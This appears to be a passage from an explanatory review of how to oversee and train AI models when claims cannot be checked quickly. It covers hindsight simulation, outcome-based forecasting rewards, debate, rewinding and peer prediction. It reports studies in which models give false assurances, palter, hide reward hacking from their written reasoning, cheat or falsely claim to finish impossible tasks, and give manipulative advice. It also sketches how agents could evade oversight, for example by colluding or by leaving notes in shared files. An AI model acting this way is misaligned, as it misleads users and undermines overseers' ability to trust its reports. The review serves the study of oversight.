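The booking assistant could see the error message, but in other cases neither the user nor the model knows the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined both situations in a simulated shop. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 5G, and could see only the prices of three products. The assistant had more information, and the researchers varied what it knew about the cheapest product. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios it knew that this product had the feature, in a third it knew that the product lacked it, and in the rest it had no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction.

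| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, it said so in 62.3% of cases before training and 9.7% afterwards. A customer who hears that the product has 5G therefore learns much less after training than before. Assuming the three situations are equally common, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards.

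Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false assurance more when the truth was unknown than when the assistant knew the product lacked the feature. This is right in percentage points (64 against 56) and in odds, the measure they tested. But the rate multiplied more in the known cases, where it rose nearly sixfold, than in the unknown ones, where it rose fourfold. It is more useful to know that, after training, the assistant said the product had the feature almost as often when it did not know the truth as when it knew the claim was true.

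Training mainly changed what the assistant said rather than what it appeared to believe. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions, and compared these with its claims to customers. They summarise the relationship in a Bullshit Index:

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims would always contradict its beliefs. The index rose by about 0.29 during training, which fits a model that had started making claims regardless of whether they were true. Such a model is hard to catch by looking for signs of lying, because it makes true and false claims in the same way.

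Customers were happier after training, with more than 80% of the assistant's answers receiving the top rating, well above the share before. The assistant also paltered more, which means it misled people with statements that were literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Liang and colleagues estimate that the harm each instance did to customers' decisions nearly doubled. An overseer who splits a report into claims and checks each one won't catch paltering unless she also has a list of what the report should have covered.

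These results come from small models in an artificial shop, with another language model classifying what the assistant said. Human judges agreed poorly with one another about what counted as paltering or empty rhetoric, so those figures are less trustworthy than the ones in the table. The unknown cases are still a good match for many event claims. If a customer asks whether the supplier posted a parcel yesterday, the agent and the customer may both not know, and a "yes" will please the customer until the parcel fails to arrive.

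### Penalising what a model writes down

Training can also make it harder for an overseer to notice such problems by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

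Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

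Among attempts that took a shortcut, those whose reasoning mentioned it were more likely to be penalised, so training favoured those that didn't mention it. This could happen without the model deciding to hide anything. In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

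The wholesaler could make the same mistake with her errand agent's logs. If she marks the agent down whenever its log records a failed call, she will soon see fewer recorded failures, but she won't know whether the agent is failing less often or just reporting fewer failures. She should reward the agent based on the result of the call, not on what it writes in the log. METR's reconstruction of the attack on Hugging Face relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to establish their motives, and a penalty on that reasoning could have removed the evidence.

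### Training a model to state what it disbelieves

In the cases so far, training led to more false claims of the kind that earned a reward. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that training on false answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. They trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on harmless but wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

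The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers it was trained on, the more often it later gave misaligned (broadly, harmful) answers to questions unrelated to the training data. After training on mathematics, the rate was 4% for the mildest errors and over 60% for the worst. The model's general abilities hardly changed. It gave wrong answers to open-ended questions, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the right answers.

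Very wrong answers are also bizarre, so this experiment varied bizarreness along with disbelief, and practice at writing nonsense could have effects of its own. A second experiment helps separate these effects by teaching the model the same false facts in two ways. The researchers generated one set of training answers by instructing a model to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. They generated the other by describing a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. Training on the second set made the model believe the false fact more and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

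Among models trained on the first set, those that still believed the truth more strongly were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another, though a fact about Pluto didn't fit the pattern. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect the cause is the conflict between the model's statements and what it still represents as true. The two sets of answers also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of belief. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any set, so screening the data would have given little warning.

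A booking agent that reads an error message and writes "booked" also contradicts its own information. If raters reward that, the effects might spread beyond bookings. This is not established, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers and didn't test reinforcement learning. They also studied facts the models already knew, not events after the models' training data ended. If their explanation is right, a claim about something the model knows nothing about should do less of this wider damage, because the model has no belief for it to contradict. Training could then make unfounded claims very common, as in the simulated shop, without making the model much worse in other ways.

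### Errors that survive review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply the argument about approval to AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They worry that this research could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

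Part of the argument applies to any review. Suppose a batch of research contains ten obvious mistakes and ten subtle ones, and reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each obvious mistake but only a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. On average, the review removes half of the 20 mistakes, and nine of the ten that remain are subtle. A second review of the same quality would catch only about 18% of those ten, and reviewers who found so few new mistakes could conclude that the work is nearly free of them.

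If the developer rewards agents for work that passes review, they learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but the reward gives them no reason to avoid the others. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect errors to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

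Many sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. Safety research has less of this protection. Whether a powerful model will behave dangerously after its release is a question about a future event, and the developer can't simply wait and see. She has to judge from indirect evidence, such as how the model behaves in tests, and people may be systematically wrong about what that evidence shows.

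Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. If the papers are independent, a reader who started at even odds should end up 99.9% confident. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and count as only one piece of evidence, the reader should be only 67% confident. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not notice which assumptions they share.

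Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can concentrate errors in AI research where nobody checks, but they don't show that this is increasingly happening, and they acknowledge that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch. They cite developers' tests from 2026 on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport difficult work, but not that the misreports are becoming concentrated where nobody checks.

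### Error, reward or choice?

When an agent falsely reports that a supplier promised Thursday delivery, the report may be an ordinary error that went uncorrected because nobody checked it. Training may instead have selected such reports because they earned good ratings. Or the agent may have chosen a claim that it knew nobody could check. A single false report usually fits all three explanations, but each predicts a different pattern across many reports.

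| Explanation | Where false claims should be most common | What more training on quick ratings should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Wherever the work is difficult, whether or not anyone can check it | Little, or reduce them as the model improves |
| Selection by reward | In situations like those where raters couldn't see the facts | Increase them |
| Deliberate choice | Wherever the model can tell that nobody will check, including in new situations | Not necessarily anything |

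Current models, including the AI analysts that METR used, make ordinary errors. These can accumulate among slow-to-check claims even if training doesn't encourage them, because people find and correct errors in quick-to-check claims first. An overseer who sees more uncorrected errors about phone calls than about invoices therefore can't conclude that the agent misreports phone calls more often. She would need to audit random samples of both kinds of claim before anyone corrects them.

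Selection by reward has the best experimental support, because several studies measured the same model before and after training. Williams and colleagues and Liang and colleagues saw false assurances rise as ratings improved. Li and colleagues' audit experiments also support it, since the amount of cheating depended on which attempts the audits covered. But all of these studies used research models, mostly small ones. The evidence for the leading models of late 2026 is more indirect. Google's result came from a small separate run, and the rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite don't come from comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Developers could make that comparison by giving the same tasks, with hidden errors, to copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

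To show that a model deliberately chose uncheckable claims, an overseer would need evidence that it recognised a claim was uncheckable and made it for that reason. Fable 5's write-up for Epoch, which played down its repeated training runs, comes close, but Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of that was intentional. The false claims of completion on impossible coding tasks are evidence against deliberate choice, because running the code would expose them, and a model that was carefully choosing uncheckable claims would have avoided them. This is weak reassurance, because tests can only count the false claims that testers can detect. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

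Written reasoning also can't fully settle whether a model is manipulating users deliberately. When Williams and colleagues asked their therapy model to explain its plans before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In one example, it planned to tell a man recovering from addiction that he needed methamphetamine to keep his job. The reasoning may record deliberate manipulation, or training may have produced the behaviour and the model then supplied a justification to fit it. Williams and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

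An overseer can run a useful test without knowing what the model intended. She gives the agent the same task many times, and each time it has to call a supplier at a number that nobody answers. In half the trials she tells it that the phone company will send her a recording within a minute, and in the other half that no recording exists. If the agent invents a conversation equally often in both, the cause is probably errors or a general habit of writing pleasing reports. If it does so mainly when no recording exists, its behaviour depends on whether she can check. That could be deliberate or a habit from training, like the therapy model's response to favourite colours.

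If she got the second result, she couldn't assume that the agent's recorded calls were typical of its unrecorded ones, however many recordings she listened to. She would have to keep the agent from knowing in advance which calls she could check. The developer could also address the cause by delaying the reward until the facts are known, or by simulating what the customer would later find out.

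## Training and judging models when the facts arrive late

Outcome feedback is a judgment of an AI's output made after its real consequences are known. A developer can use it to train a model by delaying the reward until then. Forecasting is the easiest place to try this, because a question such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in the first quarter has a public answer on a known date, and the forecaster can't change that answer by writing confidently.

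### Waiting for outcomes

The developer needs a score that makes an honest probability the best one to give. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used the log score. If p is the model's stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

reward = y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

Suppose a supplier makes 70% of its deliveries on time. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts a 70% chance of on-time delivery gets an average reward of −0.61, and a model that predicts 95% gets −0.93. False confidence, which led to better ratings in the booking experiments, lowers the model's reward here.

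Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by training on events that had already happened:

1. They froze a collection of news articles at a past date.
2. They generated yes-or-no questions about events after that date.
3. The model in training read only the frozen articles and gave a probability.
4. A separate model, the resolver, used later articles to establish whether the event had happened.
5. The log score of the forecast became the reward.

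All the events happened after the model's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. The resolver never saw the forecasts, so the model couldn't learn to influence its decisions.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 after. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also halved the average gap between the probabilities the model stated and how often the events happened. But the researchers discarded every question that the resolver couldn't settle with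 high confidence, so the model wasn't trained on events whose outcome stayed unclear.

Third-party software chose the articles in that experiment. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an agent to search for its own evidence, using 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Each question had a cutoff 7 to 90 days before its answer became known, and filters were meant to block anything published after the cutoff. On 265 new questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

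The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those on which the market was still undecided and hid the market price from the agents. The market price scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, their scores moved close to that, but none reliably beat it. Training helped the agent more with stating doubt than with finding the answer. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it answered almost every question, compared with 79% for the untrained version.

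The best forecasting systems do much better than these small models. Metaculus regularly compares the ten best AI bots, as a team, with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though either team could still be slightly better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In July, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from different questions. That comparison used 2024 forecasts from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

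An overseer can therefore get good probabilities from AI for questions like "Will the goods arrive on Thursday?" if the model has relevant evidence. It is harder to use outcomes to train an agent that acts. Forecasting models can be trained on old news because their predictions don't affect the events, such as Tesla's deliveries. But an archive can't show how a supplier would have responded to a phone call that nobody made. The agent has to make the call, and the developer has to wait for the result. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live training environment with rewards from real-world outcomes, but it too trains agents to predict events, not to bring them about.

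An outcome can also arrive on time without testing the claim. Suppose the supplier delivers on schedule 90% of the time, whether or not anyone calls. An agent that never calls but writes "She promised Thursday" will be right about the delivery nine times out of ten. Training it on delivery outcomes would teach it to forecast deliveries, but not to report calls truthfully.

### Simulating what the customer will find out

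When waiting takes too long, a developer can simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before she gives a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They tested it in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*:

1. A customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products.
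2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A simulator works out what the customer would discover afterwards, for example that the television isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
5. Training adjusts the chatbot towards the conversations that customers preferred.

Ordinary RLHF omits the third step. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model played both the customer and the simulator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its true value to the customer: −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. Training with hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and true value. With immediate ratings, satisfaction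 rose while true value fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing.

The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of the chatbot's advice. Let s stand for the facts, such as whether the television is 8K, and U for the value of the purchase given those facts. The two kinds of rating are roughly

immediate rating = Σ b(s | conversation) × U(s, purchase)

hindsight rating = Σ P(s) × U(s, purchase)

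where b is the customer's belief after the conversation and P is the simulator's estimate. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing what the customer believes. It can raise the hindsight rating only by changing what she buys. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, and the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 20%. If the chatbot says "It's 8K" and the customer is 90% convinced, the purchase looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In hindsight it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, less than the 0 for buying nothing. If the simulator read the conversation first, it might take the chatbot's word for the resolution, and the lie would pay again. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

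They argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to mislead the rater. They are right about that, but independence doesn't make the chatbot's statements true. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 80%, "It's 8K" would earn an average reward of 0.6 in hindsight, even for televisions the chatbot had no information on. If simulated goods usually arrive on time, "The supplier promised Thursday" keeps earning reward whether or not the supplier promised anything.

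A study with 200 people then compared a chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one trained on hindsight ratings:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

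A developer who collected only the data in the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so it covers less variety than its 200 participants might suggest, but the differences are large.

The shop also had a table listing every feature of every product. A booking system's error log could serve the same purpose for failed bookings, because a simulator given the log can show the customer arriving at the airport without a ticket. For a phone call that left no record, the simulator can use only general information about how such calls tend to go. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

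### How a weak judge can check a long argument

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Suppose the wholesaler's agent adds up 1,000 invoices and a second system disputes the total. The judge asks both for the running total after invoice 500. If their answers match, the disputed step comes later. Otherwise, it is in the first 500 invoices. Each question halves the range, so about ten questions narrow the dispute to a single addition, which she can do herself instead of adding up all the invoices.

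This works because the judge can see the disputed invoice. If the systems instead disagree about whether the supplier promised Thursday, the debate may quickly narrow to what the sales manager said, but it can't settle that. One debater says "Thursday", the other says "no promise", and neither has a recording. The theory of debate treats such a fact as a question to an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody in the debate can inspect, such as human judgment or an outside database. A good protocol needs few of these questions, but it still needs someone or something to answer them.

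Early experiments with language models gave judges a partial substitute for an oracle. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a story and the judge hadn't. A program marked a debater's quotation as verified if it exactly matched a passage in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same system and instructed judges not to trust unverified quotations. This turned part of a dispute about a hidden text into artifact claims, which the judge could accept without trusting either debater. A debater could still quote selectively, and the judge relied on the opponent to point this out.

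Judges who couldn't read the text were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping her reason about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that when debaters had no text to quote from, judges weren't consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone.

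Debaters without a fixed text can cite outside sources. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters were told to attach a web address to every passage they marked as evidence. The address shows the judge where to look, but she has to open it to verify the passage.

### Debates without verified quotations

Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which one model answers a programming or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and decides whether the answer is right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

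The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, since the critic could give them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as testimony. A single critique, which takes less computation, worked about as well as a debate with replies. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that critics will help less with offline events. A critic who doubts that the phone call took place has no failing input to show, so the judge can only treat its objection as testimony.

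Human judges sometimes do better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people who judged pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each, with no hidden text and no verified quotations. The share of correct judgments rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

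Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, so even after a debate the judges did only modestly better than guessing. Part of the gain came from people correcting false beliefs, which the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold at the start. Accuracy on related questions went from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues report this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence of that.

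Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, however many took part.

Developers have also begun to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies and a model judges the result. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater. Carro and colleagues describe the work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They cite another experiment in which training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

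### Rewinding the model

Debate assumes that at least one debater argues for the truth. If both debaters share a flaw or cooperate, the judge may never hear the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that does not need this assumption. It relies on the overseer's ability to save an AI model's state and return to it, which she cannot do with a human witness.

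Suppose an agent reports that more than half of 1,000 suppliers confirmed their orders. Simplified, the check works like this:

1. The agent commits to a complete list of 1,000 answers, and the overseer saves its state.
2. She asks for the answer about one randomly chosen supplier.
3. She restores the saved state, so the agent has no memory of the question, and asks about another supplier.
4. She compares each answer with the truth, which she gets from the supplier.

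Rewinding the agent to the same saved state before each answer prevents it from adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones. A separate part of the protocol checks that the agent worked out its conclusion correctly from the list.

The method suits what Guan and colleagues call robust conclusions, which stay the same when a small share of the underlying facts change. Suppose only 300 suppliers really confirmed. To make the total exceed 500, the agent needs more than 200 false answers, or over 20% of the list. Fourteen random checks would then have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. If 499 had confirmed, two false answers would be enough, and a small sample would almost certainly miss them.

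In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, the checker needed a median of about 76 oracle questions, even for a computation that would have used 67 million. Its own running time was shorter than that of doing the computation directly once the computation involved about seven million questions, and was an eighth as long for the largest computation. A company with thousands of routine event claims could avoid a lot of checking this way. A conclusion that depends on one phone call isn't robust, because changing that fact reverses it.

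The guarantee also fails if the model can store information outside the state that the overseer restores. An agent that can write to a shared file could leave itself a note about the first question. This is plausible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a message board. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. If it phones a supplier during the check, the supplier will still remember the call.

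### Questioning one model

Most people check an AI's answer by questioning a single model rather than staging a debate. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when this questioning gives a person good reason to accept a claim. An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Their verifier is a person who may make mistakes and has time for only so many questions. She accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails any check or she runs out of time.

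Every check needs a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. For example, a model might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and the organiser tests one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails at least 5% of the time. The chance that it passes 59 independent random checks is below 5%. In this small case it would be quicker to test all 20 requirements. Random checks save more work on large tasks, or where each check catches an error more often. For instance, a quick test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly misses a wrong product at most half the time. Five independent tests reduce that chance to at most about 3%.

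More checks also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the organiser wrongly finds a conflict in 2% of her checks, a perfect schedule would pass all 59 only about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for numbers of checks that keep both false acceptances and false rejections low, given the checker's skill and fatigue. They haven't measured skill or fatigue in people. Their simulations used two language models, and answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs but not others.

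Asking the agent for more details of the phone call doesn't meet the condition set by Zhang and colleagues. The agent can invent the sales manager's tone of voice as easily as her promise, so good answers, however many, don't put a limit on the chance that it made up the call. Zhang and colleagues allow questions that only seek clarification, but don't count the answers as evidence. The overseer can still use such questions to find something to check. If the agent says the manager quoted a new order number, the overseer can look for that number in the supplier's next invoice.

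### Correct verdicts and biased judges

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a protocol in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and its opponent can challenge any of them. The verifier upholds a challenge only if the report is wrong by more than a set tolerance, so a debater can distort many reports slightly, within the tolerance, and still win. Holland and colleagues prove that these distortions can pass the judge information about a matter that isn't under debate, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

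Their result is mathematical, not an experiment with language models, but the supplier's case shows how it could happen. Suppose the debate is about whether a delivery was late, and a dozen true facts would each prove that it was. A debater could choose the ones that make the supplier look dishonest. The judge would rightly decide that the delivery was late, but might also cancel a good contract. Holland and colleagues suggest testing for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits the debater's choice but requires more checking. An overseer can also reduce the harm by giving only the verdict to whoever manages the contract.

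Judges also have biases. The researchers whose reanalysis suggested that evaluators had benefited from knowledge the models lacked also ran two new experiments, in which they told evaluators that the system was correct most of the time but not always. The simple oversight protocols they tested gave no overall advantage. In the main experiment, participants in both groups grew more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. An overseer could guard against it by writing down her own answer, or at least what would change her mind, before reading the agent's answer.

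### Scoring answers by agreement

If nobody knows the truth, a developer can compare an answer with what another model would have said. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to a second. Language models assign a probability to each token of a text. If the second model gives the tokens of the answer the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise is

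exp(−average of log p₁, …, log p_T)

If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 80%, the answer has a surprise of 1.25. If the model gives it 2%, the surprise is 50. In one example, a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the correct year is 1941, and a second model gives "1942" a low probability.

Researchers evaluate such a signal by measuring how often it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. This rate is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. On a broad test of knowledge, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The gap was largest for one pair of similar-sized models from different families, at 0.90 against 0.50. The second model didn't need to be much more capable, so differences between the families probably mattered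 more. On trivia questions answered from memory, however, one model's own uncertainty (0.82) did better than a different model's surprise (0.75).

Surprise is a suitable test for facts that many people have written about, but it can't show whether a particular routine event happened. A second model would rate "The supplier confirmed the delivery by phone" equally plausible whether or not anyone called, because suppliers do this every day. It would rate a true report that the sales manager had quit that morning as much less plausible.

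Peer prediction goes further and rewards a model when its answer helps to predict another's. In a simple version, the reward is

log(probability of B's answer given A's answer ÷ probability of B's answer beforehand)

Suppose a supplier is equally likely to promise delivery on Thursday or Friday. Two agents listen to separate calls with the supplier, and each reports the right day 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their reports match in 82% of cases. A match scores log(0.82 ÷ 0.5) = 0.49 and a mismatch scores log(0.18 ÷ 0.5) = −1.02, so agents that listen and report honestly average 0.22. If agent A skips its call and always says "Thursday", it matches only half the time and averages −0.26, so the overseer can penalise invented reports without learning what the supplier said.

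Suppose both agents skip the call and copy the delivery day from the supplier's website. They match every time, even if the website is out of date, and each earns 0.49, more than twice the reward for listening. Two agents that learned the same habits from similar training could do this without communicating. The overseer would need agents with different information and weaknesses, and would have to keep them from agreeing on an answer in advance.

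*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The expert was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, about the size of the smallest Llama. The scores correlated with accuracy across subjects, and larger models earned higher scores over 85 subjects. But the models had relevant knowledge of these subjects. If several models know nothing about a particular call, their agreement can show only that they make the same guess.

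Larger groups don't remove this problem. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 forecasting bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question and did far worse than the team of the best ten. Weak members and shared mistakes could both explain this. Averaging reduces errors in different directions, but not an error that all the members share.

### Does honesty carry over?

The remaining hope is that a model trained to be honest about claims the overseer can check will stay honest about the rest. Training on checkable claims alone can't guarantee this, because a model that always reports truthfully earns exactly the same reward on them as one that does so only when someone can check. The developer should at least keep ratings of uncheckable claims out of training, because those ratings can favour the second model, as in the booking experiment. Even then, which of the two models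 she gets depends on how the training generalises.

In some tests, honesty learned in one subject carried over modestly to others. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots only on shopping conversations, then tested them on other subjects. Training on hindsight ratings improved the average score on four hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly, to 0.43. Hindsight training also made the model slightly less likely to flatter users, while immediate ratings made it slightly more likely to. But these tests have known answers, so they don't show how a model behaves when it can detect that nobody will check.

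*Spilling the Beans* (2025) comes closer to that question. Its researchers trained models to say, when asked afterwards, whether an answer they had given was true, and examined whether the models would then also admit to hidden objectives. To find out what made the honesty spread, they chose hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer and so seemed to believe it. They tried two kinds of training example:

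- In one set, the admissions matched the truth but contradicted the model's belief. The wider honesty mostly disappeared.
- In the other, the admissions matched the model's belief but not the truth. Much of the wider honesty came back.

A developer who wants honesty to generalize therefore needs to reward a model for reporting what it believes, which is harder than rewarding it for being right. Suppose the sales manager did promise Thursday but has forgotten. If the overseer asks her, marks the agent's true report as false and trains on that verdict, the agent learns to contradict its own evidence. A wrong label on an event claim could then make the model less honest elsewhere, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found when they trained a model to assert things it disbelieved.

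Evidence from agents at work is less encouraging. *K-Bench* (2026) evaluated models on scientific requests from real users. Models overclaimed in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, and the rate didn't track general ability. One GPT-5.6 model overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, though their overall quality was nearly the same. Training a model to do scientific work well evidently doesn't also make it report that work accurately. The comparison can't identify which part of training caused the difference, so it doesn't rule out that training directly on honesty would carry over.

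Training on checkable answers may even make a model less honest. If a wrong answer earns no less than "I don't know", the model gains by guessing. *Honesty Is a Race*, a 2026 paper on training with verifiable rewards, tries to predict when this kind of training teaches a model to bluff. An agent that has learned to bluff about mathematics could also bluff about a phone call, where nobody grades its answer.

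None of these experiments trained a model on checkable claims and then audited its reports of offline events when it had reason to think nobody would check them. A developer could run this test by reserving some calls that the agent believes are unrecorded, recording them with the suppliers' consent, and never training on the results. Training on them could teach the agent to recognise the reserved calls, which would then no longer show how it reports calls it believes are unrecorded.

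### Matching the method to the claim

| Method | Claims it suits | Delay it tolerates | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for outcomes | Forecasts with a public result | Days to about three months in current experiments | The outcome may not depend on whether the agent's report was true |
| Simulated hindsight | Advice with consequences that a simulator can predict | Any, since nobody waits | The simulator may lack the facts of the particular case |
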